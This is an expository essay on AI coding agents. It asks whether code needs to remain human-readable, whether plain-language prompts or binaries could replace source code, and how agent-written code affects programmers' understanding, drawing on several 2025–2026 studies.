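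The strongest agents sometimes avoid writing an awkward language directly. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma (2026) tested six agents on languages designed to be difficult. One of these languages, Brainfuck, has eight one-character commands and no names. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code, and corrected errors in the Python. Hopper and Backus had likewise used a program to produce code that people found tedious to write. The agents may have chosen Python because abstractions make programming easier for them too, or just because they had seen so much of it.

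Vera, a programming language for AI models, has no variable names. The code refers to a value by its type and a number, so daysOverdue would become something like "whole number 0". Every function must also state what it requires and what it guarantees, which software can check. Alasdair Allan, who created Vera, tested six models on 50 problems, and ecosyste.ms' *VeraBench* (2026) lists the results. Five did better in Python, including Claude Opus 4, which scored 96% in Python and 88% in Vera. The sixth, Kimi K2.5, scored 100% in Vera and 86% in Python. Each figure comes from a single run, and Allan notes that results can vary between runs.

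No model had trained on Vera, so each had to learn it from a manual in the prompt. They still solved most of the problems, which shows that models can write short programs without variable names. However, functions in Vera still have names, the problems came with descriptions, and the models wrote new code rather than changing somebody else's. Variable names may matter more when an agent has to find one rule in a large program.

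A language designed for AI can still be readable to people. Jordan Hubbard, a co-founder of the FreeBSD operating system, designed NanoLang for AI models (Willison, 2026, *jordanhubbard/nanolang*). It requires tests, has an unambiguous syntax, and is described as readable for people as well.

ploeh blog's *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* argues that models should not write machine code even if nobody reads the result. Machine code is not portable, and a compiler for a strict language can reject whole categories of errors before the program runs. The post recommends a language with as many automatic checks as possible, even if people would find it inconvenient to write. This is a good reason to keep source code, but not necessarily code that people can read. A compiler that rejects a customer's name where lateFee expects a whole number would do the same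 for f.

### A lasting need or a habit from training?

Nearly all of these results could be due to models' familiarity with human code rather than its readability. Models learned from code written by people, so they have seen countless names like daysOverdue and a great deal of Python, but very little Vera. Ustynov himself raises this problem, which he calls the "training distribution paradox". Arranging code in a way that would suit agents better could make them perform worse at first, because their training contained few examples of it. If future models learn mostly from code by other models, or from their own attempts, as in Shavit's comparison with chess and Go, they could come to depend less on human conventions.

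However models are trained, they would still need some of what readable code provides. A model can't learn from training that the 30 in the billing program's six instructions counts days, so somebody has to record it. Any reader that spends time or computation on reading also benefits from being able to skip most of a program, which Parnas's modules were meant to allow. But neither need requires text that people can read. If all models used q7 to mean "days overdue", that name would work as well for them as daysOverdue, though people would have to look up what it meant.

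An experiment could separate these possibilities by training three models from scratch on the same programs with different names and comments. One model would get the original English. Another would get a consistent invented vocabulary, in which lateFee might always be vorZil, along with enough translations to learn what the words mean. For the third, the researchers would delete the comments and choose new random names for every program. All three models would then edit programs that none had seen, each in the style it had trained on. The researchers would compare their success rates and token use. Some tasks should depend only on what the code does, and others on what it is for.

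If the model trained on random names did as well as the others, even on tasks that depend on a program's purpose, today's models would rely on names only because their training code had meaningful ones. If it did worse, but the model trained on the invented vocabulary did as well as the one trained on English, models would need meaningful names, but not ones that people understand. Companies would then have no financial reason to keep code readable for people. Training large models would be expensive, and small ones might behave differently. A cheaper experiment would be to train an existing model further on code with the invented vocabulary and measure how much of its disadvantage disappears.

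English could also turn out to be better than the invented vocabulary because people will presumably go on describing what they want in ordinary language. An agent asked to cap late fees at 3% can search the program for "late fee" and find lateFee at once, but it would have to translate the request before it could find vorZil.

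## Can plain-language instructions replace source code as source code replaced machine code?

Coding agents turn plain-language requests into source code, much as compilers turn source code into machine code. Hardly any programmers read the machine code, and some now ask why they should still read the source code.

### The case for the analogy

*Coding agents as the new compilers* (2026), a blog post, draws on its author's experience of starting out as a programmer when people still wrote assembly language. Some of the author's older colleagues used to check the assembly code that their tools produced, but over time they came to trust the tools and stopped. A few experts went on tuning assembly code by hand, for instance to get the most out of a games console, but very few newcomers learned it. The author expects that writing clean, elegant Python may likewise become a specialist skill.

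Programmers trusted compilers before compilers were perfect. Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, recalls that early compilers had bugs, particularly when they tried to make programs faster, and that every manufacturer's compiler had its own quirks. Assembly code remained the "court of last resort" for programmers who couldn't explain what a program was doing, but they needed it less and less as compilers improved. If AI models become as reliable as compilers are now, it might be just as sensible to stop reading the code they write. That would also save a great deal of time for a team that has eight times as much code to review as it did in 2024.

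Specification-driven development is an attempt to work this way. People write and maintain a specification, and coding agents write the code from it. *Coding agents as the new compilers* describes an approach in which people define how the software should work, make sure the agents have the background information they need, and pay for enough computing power to generate spare versions in case some fail. People also insist on tests, including some done by people, for which a named person is accountable. The specification consists of ordinary text files, which people often write with an AI model. To lower the late fee, someone would change a sentence in one of these files, and the agents would change the code and run the tests without anyone opening lateFee.

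Stephen Cass goes further in a proposal relayed by Slashdot, in which programmers would edit a prompt and generate the software from it from scratch each time. They would still choose algorithms and decide how the parts of a program fit together, but the prompt would be the source, meaning the text they store, edit and compare with earlier versions. They could delete the generated program at any time, as they can delete a compiled file today.

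Whether plain-language instructions can replace source code depends on how closely translating them into source code resembles compiling source code into machine code. For compiling, computer scientists have worked out exactly what a correct translation is.

### What a correct compiler guarantees

Let p be a source program and B(p) the set of observable behaviours that the rules of its language allow. An observable behaviour includes the inputs the program reads, the outputs it produces, and whether it stops normally, stops with an error or runs forever. Let C(p) be the machine code that a compiler produces from p. The compiler is correct if the following holds for every program p whose behaviour is defined:

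```
B(C(p)) ⊆ B(p)
```

This means the compiled program can do only what the source program allows. Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* why requiring the two sets to be equal would be too strict. Suppose a line of C adds the results of two functions, and one function prints A while the other prints B. C does not fix which function runs first, so B(p) contains both AB and BA. The compiler may choose the first order, and then the compiled program always prints AB.

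The condition that p's behaviour is defined matters because C does not define the result of some operations, such as reading the twelfth number in a list of ten. If a program does this, the compiled version may crash, print nonsense or appear to work, and the compiler is still correct.

The late-fee rule looks like this in C if the program calculates in whole cents:

```
int lateFeeCents(int daysOverdue, int balanceCents) {
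    if (daysOverdue > 30) return balanceCents * 5 / 100;
    return 0;
}
```

With a balance of 1,999 cents, the multiplication on day 31 gives 9,995. C drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers, so the fee is 99 cents. On day 30 the fee is 0. Every correct compiler gives these results, even if the programmer never thought about either case.

CompCert is a C compiler for software that lives may depend on, and its developers have proved that it satisfies this relation. They first had to define B mathematically for the C programs that CompCert accepts and for each processor's assembly language. CompCert translates a program in 15 steps, and each step has its own proof that the program it produces does only what the program it receives allows. Together, these proofs show that the final program does only what the original allows. A proof assistant, a program that checks every line of a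 proof, has checked the whole proof.

According to CompCert's manual, the proof covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, but not the last stage, in which other tools turn assembly code into a finished file. It also doesn't cover how long a program runs or how much memory it uses. And CompCert would preserve a mistake in the source code. If the source code charges the fee on day 31 but the customer's contract allows 45 days, the compiled program will still charge it on day 31.

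Most programmers use compilers that nobody has proved correct. The manual quotes researchers who tested compilers with random C programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong machine code for another. They found no such errors in the proved part of CompCert after about six years of processor time. These results partly support the analogy, because they show that people manage with imperfect translators. But anyone who finds a compiler that makes lateFeeCents return 100 in our example can point to the source code, the result and the rule about division, and the compiler's developers would have to agree that it is a bug.

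The translator does not have to be trustworthy by itself. Leroy describes a method in which a second program, called a validator, compares each compiled program with its source and rejects the compiled program unless the validator can establish that the relation holds. A validator that has been proved correct makes an unreliable translator as safe to use as a proved compiler, although it may reject some good translations. An AI model that makes mistakes could therefore serve as the compiler, provided that there is an exact source to compare its output with.

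### What a prompt leaves open

Suppose a manager gives a coding agent the instruction "Charge 5% after 30 days". For a balance of 1,999 cents, 5% is 99.95 cents. The agent has to decide whether day 30 already counts and what to do with the fraction, which gives four possible programs:

| Program | Fee on day 30 | Fee on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Charges from day 30, drops fractions | 99 cents | 99 cents |
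| Charges from day 30, rounds to the nearest cent | 100 cents | 100 cents |
| Charges from day 31, drops fractions | 0 | 99 cents |
| Charges from day 31, rounds to the nearest cent | 0 | 100 cents |

All four are reasonable readings of the sentence, which also leaves open whether the 30 days start with the invoice or the due date, and whether the company charges the fee once or every month. The sentence excludes some programs, such as one that charges 50%, but people who agree about that can still disagree about day 30, so there is no agreed set B(p) for this p. Without such a set, we cannot define a correct translation of the prompt or prove that an agent has produced one. If the agent's program charges 99 cents and the finance department expected 100, the company can't show that the agent broke a rule.

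Another common objection to the analogy is that AI models are random and may write a different program each time they receive the same prompt. Loukides, borrowing a phrase from Kevlin Henney, argues that programmers need a "repository of determinism", a text that specifies exactly what the machine will do. He argues that source code, unlike a prompt, is such a text.

A model chooses each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much its choices vary. Developers can set the temperature to zero, or fix the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. In principle, the same model then writes the same program whenever it gets the same prompt. Loukides points out that this stops working when someone edits the prompt or the AI company updates the model.

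Even if fixing the seed always worked, it would remove only the randomness. The agent might write the 99-cent program every time, but the manager's sentence would be as ambiguous as before, and nobody at the company would have chosen 99 cents. A C compiler that picked at random from several correct translations each time it ran would annoy anyone trying to track down a fault, but lateFeeCents would still return 99, because every translation would stay within B(p). Reliable results therefore depend more on an exact source than on a repeatable translator.

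The two problems combine when people regenerate a whole program from an edited prompt, as Cass suggests. Suppose the billing prompt leaves 20 choices open, and the model has a 95% chance of making each one the same way as last time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 stay the same is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Someone who only wanted to reword a reminder email would also change the program's behavior somewhere else almost two times out of three. The 20 and the 95% are invented, but the risk grows with the number of open choices, and a large program has far more than 20.

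A company can avoid this by keeping the generated code and having the agent edit it, which is how people mostly use coding agents now. But then the code determines the fee and contains decisions that are not in the prompt, so the prompt is no longer the real source.

### Dijkstra's objection and a reply

Dijkstra rejected programming in ordinary language in the late 1970s. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (EWD667), he considers the argument that life would be easier for people if machines did more of the work of understanding them. He replies that communicating across an interface adds work of its own, so a badly chosen interface can increase the work on both sides rather than just moving it from one to the other.

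Dijkstra supports this with the history of mathematics. In his account, Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and algebra in the Islamic world died out when it returned to words after a timid attempt at symbols. European mathematics advanced once people such as Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz designed formal notations. A formal text only has to obey a few simple rules, which exclude many kinds of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in ordinary language. Dijkstra thought this was why schoolchildren could now do what had once taken a genius. He writes that what we call the naturalness of our native languages is mostly the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". "Charge 5% after 30 days" is a mild example, since it sounds complete but isn't.

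Dijkstra also imagined a world in which people had only ever been able to instruct computers in their native language. He guessed that computer science would then consist mainly of working out how to get from that language to a sufficiently well-defined formal system, and that this might take a few thousand years.

He ended by saying he suspected such machines would be as hard to build as to use. They were hard to build, but millions of people who can't program now get useful software by asking for it, so he seems to have overestimated how hard they would be to use.

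The obvious reply to Dijkstra is that human programmers have always worked from ambiguous requests. A programmer who hears "charge 5% after 30 days" asks whether day 30 counts, checks the contract, guesses how to round, shows the manager some sample bills and corrects whatever the manager doesn't like. Programmers do this even though nobody has ever defined B(p) for a manager's sentence. A coding agent can ask the same questions and produce the same samples. Many ambiguities are also harmless. If the program calculates in whole cents, the order in which it adds the fees doesn't matter, and a good specification can deliberately leave it open, just as C leaves open which of two functions runs first. This is one reason a specification can be much shorter than the code.

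This is a good answer to the claim that people can't usefully instruct machines in ordinary language. It is less convincing as an argument for replacing source code, because the human programmer writes the answers down in the source code. Two years later, a colleague can look at lateFeeCents to find out whether day 30 counts. If the company keeps only the prompt, the answers have to go into the prompt: "Charge the fee once, from the 31st day after the due date. Calculate in whole cents and round half a cent up." Each answer makes the prompt more exact and more like a program. Loukides expects people to develop stylised forms of human language with fewer ambiguities, perhaps with official standards. Dijkstra imagined roughly this development taking a few thousand years, though it would presumably take less time, since formal languages already exist.

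The text has to be more exact when more is at stake and when mistakes are harder to see. Loukides thinks a prompt might eventually be enough for small jobs, such as drawing a graph from two columns of a spreadsheet. The user can look at the graph and ask again if it's wrong. With the billing program, an error of one cent per bill comes to $10,000 over a million bills, and no single customer is likely to notice.

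Specification-driven development deals with some of this through its tests. A test that expects a fee of 100 cents for a balance of 1,999 cents on day 31 is as exact as source code, though only for that one case. Generating several versions could also help people find what they left unspecified. If the company runs two versions on last month's bills and one charges 99 cents where the other charges 100, somebody has to decide which to charge. But if both versions come from the same model, they may both drop the fraction of a cent because the model tends to write code that way, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the request was clear.

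### Musk's forecast that AI would write binaries directly

So far the agent has written source code, whether or not anybody reads it. Elon Musk predicted that this step would disappear too, at a meeting with the staff of his AI company xAI on 11 February 2026, which he made public (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). Maybe by the end of the year, he said, "you don't even bother doing coding, the AI just creates the binary directly" (transcript, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, 2026). He added that the AI's binary could be much more efficient than any compiler's. A few minutes earlier, one of his engineers had told the same audience that AI models now wrote decent code, but that "you still need to review and give feedback".

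By early December 2026, plain-language instructions had not replaced source code. Coding agents still write source code, and compilers still translate it. Musk's own companies still treat source code as valuable. In July they published the source code of their coding tool, Grok Build (Jin, 2026, *Исходный код Grok Build Илона Маска открыли для всех. Лимиты сброшены*). After criticism of how Grok handled users' code, Musk also promised to publish all the code of the social network X (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*), which would be useful only if outsiders could read it.

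AI models have nevertheless become much better at working close to the machine. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, asked four models to translate 20 small C programs into assembly language. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded only 28% to 35% of the time, depending on the type of processor. Many of the failures were basic errors, such as using instructions that don't exist.

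In *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested newer models on the machine code itself. He gave six models a program of about 1,500 bytes, written as ones and zeros, and a short request for a change. The models had no tools and one attempt. They had to answer with replacement bits, and hidden tests checked whether the edited program made the requested change and still did everything else correctly. One kind of task was to change a limit from 56 to 84, and another was to change "20 or more" to "more than 20". A similar edit to the late-fee program, replacing the 7E in its second instruction with 7C, would make the company charge customers from day 30 instead of day 31.

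Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 491 of 500 attempts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 48% of attempts, and in 98% when the prompt included the output of a disassembler, a program that shows machine code as written instructions. The other four models succeeded in at most 38%, even with that output. Source code made little difference to most models' results.

This contradicts critics who say that AI models can't produce correct machine code at all. It could help a company repair a program whose source code has been lost. But the result is still far from what Musk predicted. The programs were tiny, a compiler had produced them, and no task required changing more than 49 bytes. The experiment doesn't show that any model can build a large program from scratch.

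Even a model that could work directly in binary would have to be worth the cost. *Why "Skip the Code, Ship the Binary" Is a Category Error*, a blog post from the month of Musk's speech, quotes the software developer Glauber Costa as saying that compilers already solve this problem and use only processor time, which is cheaper than tokens. In one of Chacón Sartori's tasks, DeepSeek's model used 49,516 tokens to find and make a one-byte change from the bits alone, but 3,730 with the disassembler's output. The disassembler, an ordinary program that follows fixed rules, saved more than 90% of the tokens.

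Costa's second argument would hold even if tokens became much cheaper. If an AI model became better at compiling than today's compilers, it would make sense to have it write a better compiler once and use that for every program. Musk may well be right that AI can sometimes beat a compiler's output, but once AlphaDev's sorting routines were in a C++ library, ordinary programs could use them without further help from an AI model.

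Portability is also difficult because most phones need different machine code from a typical desktop computer. For this reason, Cass would keep a layer of compilation, though he would give up readable source code. An AI model could write a separate binary for each type of processor, but without a common source, each binary would be a new translation of the same vague request. The binaries could therefore behave differently, and a customer might see a fee of 99 cents on the phone and 100 cents on the printed bill.

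Someone also has to check the result, and with source code a reviewer can see which lines changed between two versions and who changed them. The software consultancy Thoughtworks warns that without source code, companies would lose the ability to audit their software for security flaws, malicious code and licence breaches. Examining a binary takes far more effort than reading source code, but security experts do it, and AI models can help them, so the post goes too far when it argues that binaries make this kind of review impossible.

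Mistakes like Opus 5.5's would be hard for a checker to catch. It failed 11 times in the whole experiment, and in ten of those cases its edit differed from the compiler's version by a single bit. In Chacón Sartori's example, one bit can decide whether the processor treats a number as one that may be negative. In the billing program, a bill that is due in three days is −3 days overdue. If that bit is wrong, the processor reads −3 as 4,294,967,293, which is more than 30, so the program charges a late fee to a customer who isn't late. Tests with overdue bills would all pass. In C, the same mistake would be the word `unsigned` in front of `int daysOverdue`, which a reviewer would at least have a chance of noticing.

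## What happens to people's understanding when AI writes the code?

A programmer who writes the late-fee rule by hand has to decide whether day 30 counts, and will probably remember the decision for a while. Naur considered this kind of knowledge the main product of programming. Someone who asks a coding agent for the same rule can get a working function without noticing there was a decision to make. But they could also read the code, try it out and ask the agent about it, and end up knowing as much as if they had written it themselves. Several recent experiments compare what people know afterwards.

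### Building a game with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page with a variant of tic-tac-toe. The board has 25 squares, players place two symbols per turn, and a full row or column wins. The researchers randomly gave each student one of two tools, both using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly. The other was a chatbot that could not see the files and offered only general advice and generic snippets of a few lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

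The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own program. They could see only the lines of code that a question was about.

| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
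| What would happen if someone changed it in this way? | 74% | 75% |

Averaged over the four types, the students with the agent got about 67% right and those with the chatbot about 84%. The gap is more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large.

The biggest difference is in recognising one's own code. A student who guessed would be right half the time, so the agent group did little better than chance. However, people remember what they have typed, and someone can forget a line's exact wording and still know how the program works. The results for the questions about purpose are more worrying, because a maintainer needs that knowledge. Maintainers also have to predict what a change will do, and the two groups did equally well on questions about that. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, but both groups got a quarter of them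 wrong. Perhaps working with an agent also teaches people how a program behaves, but less about the code that produces that behaviour.

The agent group had more to remember, since their main files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot group. But the gap remained when the researchers allowed for how complete each program was.

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their own program: a win for taking all four corners, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone could use only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. The agent group scored roughly 4 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 16 points lower to 24 points higher.

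The researchers explain this as two effects that nearly cancelled out. They estimate that starting from a better program raised the agent group's score by 17.7 points, while weaker comprehension lowered it by 20.4. Other influences added 6.5, which leaves the difference of about 4. These estimates are less certain than they look because the researchers randomly assigned the tools but not comprehension. Students who understood their code better may also have been more careful or more capable in ways that a short test of background knowledge missed.

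How students used the agent also seemed to matter. Six sometimes typed their next request without reviewing the agent's last edits, so the tool accepted those edits automatically. They averaged 62% on the questions, while the seven who sometimes approved changes file by file averaged 78%. The second group also knew more about web programming beforehand, but the pattern remained when the researchers accounted for that. Their average was still below the chatbot group's, so reviewing code may teach people less than writing it. These results are only suggestive because the groups were so small.

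Students also understood their programs better when the agent had written shorter code with fewer comments. This gives AI companies a reason to make agents write concisely, but they don't seem to have done so. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Position* that agents' solutions to the problems in SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the reference solutions. They argue that researchers have concentrated on what agents can do alone and neglected whether people can check and steer them.

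The students mostly knew how well they understood, since their ratings of their own understanding rose and fell with their scores. They still preferred the agent to the chatbot. Even the students who had just used the chatbot rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 for future tasks and the chatbot only 2.7. They rated having both and switching between them 4.1.

### Learning an unfamiliar tool

Understanding a program is different from learning a skill that will help with the next one. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested skill learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 developers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a collection of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half could use a chat assistant based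 on GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study. The group with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. However, everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

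The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code and smallest on questions about reading it. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to work out the causes themselves. If so, people who use AI may get less practice in the skill they most need to supervise it. A reviewer can follow each line of the billing program and still miss that it charges customers on the wrong day.

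The average hides large differences between people. From screen recordings, the researchers sorted 24 of the developers with AI into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
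| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find or check for errors | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the developers without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. This suggests that people can have AI write code and still learn if they make an effort to understand it. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also points out that the groups are small and that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of the differences between them.

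Asking for explanations did not help in every study. In Balepur's experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged only 64% on the questions about it, although they had done slightly better than most on the test of background knowledge. They may have asked because they were already confused.

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes experts who get worse because they stop practising from novices who never become good. Shen and Tamkin's result is about failing to gain a skill, since Trio was new to all the participants, including those who had been programming for seven years or more. It doesn't show that experienced programmers who start using AI will forget how to program.

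### Having to explain code before using it

If people learn from AI-written code only when they make an effort to understand it, a tool could require that effort. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested an "explanation gate" that blocks code from Claude 3.5 Sonnet until the user explains in their own words why it works. Another model, GPT-4o, grades the explanation from 1 to 5 and lets the code through if it scores at least 3. Otherwise it asks questions that point towards what is missing. In the billing example, "it returns the late fee" would fail because it only repeats the function's name. An explanation that the fee starts on day 31 because the code checks for more than 30 days would be more likely to pass.

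The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of short programming courses. They had 90 minutes to build a web application in which students sign up for courses, using React, a tool none of them had used professionally. A third worked by hand, a third had unrestricted AI, and a third had AI with the gate. The two groups with AI did about equally well, passing 92% and 89% of the tests, compared with 65% for those who worked by hand. The gate increased the average time from 48 minutes to 65, and 72% of its users at first called it annoying or an obstacle.

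Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and planted a fault in each participant's program. The correct program waits for the server to confirm that a student has joined a course before it shows the course on the screen. The faulty version showed the course immediately, so it could vanish when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to repair it. Of those who had used unrestricted AI, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those with the gate and 31% of those who had worked by hand. The six people who succeeded after using unrestricted AI had asked it for an average of 4.2 explanations, while the others had asked for 0.4.

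The difference between 77% and 39% is large, but the gate may have prepared people for this particular fault. Its standard question included "How does it handle state updates?", which asks how the program keeps track of changes, the part Sankaranarayanan broke. The grading guide's example of an answer that just passes even explains `await`, the word Sankaranarayanan had removed, which makes the program wait. So the experiment is good evidence that explaining a piece of code helps people repair that piece, but weaker evidence that they understood the rest of the program. Sankaranarayanan also concedes that the delay may have helped, separately from the explaining. An experiment could test both possibilities by planting faults in parts of the program that the gate's question doesn't mention, and by making a fourth group wait without explaining anything.

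### Studies more favourable to AI

AI assistance does not always reduce understanding. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) summarises a large university study in which AI improved performance on programming tasks. The researchers found no significant difference in conceptual understanding between AI and traditional learning resources.

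Experiments outside programming suggest that AI's effect on learning depends on whether people still do the practising themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial in which about 1,000 secondary-school students practised mathematics, some with a tutor based on GPT-4. The tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48%, but in a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without the tutor. In another trial, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI model assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. The review does not treat this explanation as settled, because the researchers randomly assigned the tools rather than how people used them, and could observe only part of that use. The trials also taught very different skills.

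The explanation gate fits this pattern. The participants did the explaining, and an AI model told them what they had missed. A person could do the same job in a code review, but in this experiment would have had to respond to 412 explanations from 26 people.

Agents can also save a lot of effort on code that somebody else wrote. Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, gave 24 developers tasks for getting started on an existing program. With GitHub's Copilot agent, the developers needed 61.7% less time than with a Copilot assistant that only answers questions, and they reported a 57.4% lower workload. Their code was not significantly more correct. The developers moved from working with the tool to passively supervising it, and Appelt and Glauben worry that this will erode skills. The concern is reasonable, but they did not measure what the developers understood.

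### Short tasks and older models

The three experiments that found harm each took no more than about two hours and tested people straight afterwards, but working programmers return to the same code for months. The gap in understanding could narrow over that time. Someone who had an agent write the late-fee rule may learn it properly the first time a customer complains, and someone who wrote it by hand may have forgotten it by then. Anthropic acknowledges that Shen and Tamkin's study does not settle whether an immediate quiz predicts long-term skill.

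Participants also had little reason to care about the code. Balepur's students took part for extra course credit, and only 16% expected to have to extend or change their program. A programmer who would be held responsible for a billing error might read more carefully, unless a deadline leaves no time.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. It finds that newer users practise differently from earlier ones in a way consistent with AI use, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the difference.

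The experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far less capable than the models programmers use now. Newer models could make the problem worse or better. They can work for hours on a single request, which leaves people fewer occasions to look at the code or think about it. Anthropic expected agents such as Claude Code to affect learning more than the chat assistant did, though it had not tested this. But better models can explain code better, and may leave fewer errors for people to find. If they also write far more code, people have more to understand. Balepur's students struggled to recognise parts of a program of about 125 lines, and the unsupervised agent Ronacher described added 75,000 lines.

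The results also may not apply to experienced engineers, who know better what to ask and what to check. In Balepur's experiment, students who knew more about web programming understood their own code better with either tool. But with the agent, this knowledge made little difference to how well their first program worked. A teacher or manager who looked only at whether the program worked would have had trouble telling which students understood their code.

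### From one programmer to a team

These experiments tested people individually, but most large programs belong to teams, and nobody in a team needs to understand everything. If one colleague knows the billing rules and another knows how the program sends emails, each would do badly on a quiz about the other's part, yet together they can change the program safely. But it is also possible that each programmer understands the changes their own agent made while nobody knows how those changes fit together.

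Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, proposes terms for what a team can lose. Programmers have long spoken of technical debt, the shortcuts in code that save time now and make later changes more expensive. Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, adds two kinds:

- **Cognitive debt** is the loss of a team's shared understanding of how its system works. Other writers use this term, or "comprehension debt", for the gap between a program and what an individual knows about it.
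- **Intent debt** is the lack of a written record of what the system is for, what limits it must respect and why people made the decisions they did.

Suppose everyone on the billing program's team knows that the 30 days come from an agreement with a hospital group, but nobody has written it down. The team has intent debt but, on this point, no cognitive debt. If everyone who knows then leaves, their successors have both. A team with excellent records that none of its current members have read has cognitive debt, which it could reduce by reading them. Coding agents are affected mainly by intent debt, because they can use a reason only if it is written down.

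Storey argues that AI may reduce technical debt, since it can tidy code and write tests, while the other two kinds of debt grow. Writing code, even messy code, makes people think about what it should do, but they may accept an agent's code without thinking about this. The debts can also make one another worse. A team that does not understand its program makes poor changes, which make the program harder to understand. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) proposes a similar cycle in scientific software as a hypothesis for others to test.

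Storey's main example is a student team in an entrepreneurship course. The team had been adding features quickly, but in week 7 or 8 it could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code. When Storey met with them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system should work together.

The story illustrates cognitive debt well but can't show that AI causes it. The diagnosis comes from conversations with one team, with no comparison to teams that wrote their code by hand. Inexperienced students in a hurry could get into the same trouble without AI. This team may even have chosen sensibly. Storey notes that they were right to seek quick reactions to their ideas, and a team that will abandon most of its prototypes gains little from understanding all of them thoroughly.

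Cognitive debt is hard to measure because it doesn't appear in the code. Storey suggests watching for indirect signs: team members are reluctant to change the program, their changes have unexpected results, newcomers take a long time to become useful, or only one or two people know how things work. An old program written entirely by hand can produce all of these signs too. A company could learn more by regularly asking several team members to predict what a change will do and then making the change in a test copy.

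Storey also worries that teams will not notice the debt. She cites Shaw and Nave's finding that people who accept AI's answers with little scrutiny become more confident even when the AI is wrong. Balepur's students, by contrast, had a fairly accurate idea of how well they understood their code, but they were judging small programs they had just finished. It would be much harder for a team member to judge what colleagues know about a system that changes every day.

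Some practitioners reject the premise. Like Shavit, they compare relying on AI to managers trusting their staff, although a manager can usually ask the person who did the work. Others argue that people can reconstruct what they need to know when the need arises. But people can't reconstruct a reason that nobody recorded, such as the agreement with the hospital group.

### What a team can do about it

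Storey has suggested that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before it goes into use. That would prevent a lot of cognitive debt, but a team with eight times as much code to review would lose much of the speed it gained from AI.

Other measures are more selective. Programmers can walk colleagues through code they did not write themselves, or meet after a failure to work out what happened. Since generating code now takes little effort, a team could also have an agent rebuild a feature with a different design and compare the versions. Storey advises against simply letting AI write the documentation, because the team would get explanations without doing the thinking that produces understanding.

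Storey's *Cognitive Tours* (2026) describes a tool that puts this advice into practice. Developers use it to map the decisions, user needs, pieces of code, tests and open questions they consider important, and then write guided tours of the map. A tour of the billing program might lead from the contract to the decision about 30 days, then to lateFee, and then to the test for day 31. AI compares the map with recent changes, points out what is missing or out of date, and asks why the team made a decision. People write the answers unless they ask AI for a draft.

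While preparing the tool for a course, Storey made more than 20 commits in one evening with AI and recorded none of the decisions on her own map. The next day, the AI check found that one decision, to give each student team a separate site and database, contradicted an earlier one that the map still listed as valid. A new colleague would have learned the opposite of what the code did from the map. Storey added the explanation some days later. She found the work tedious but says it helped her get back into the project after some weeks away.

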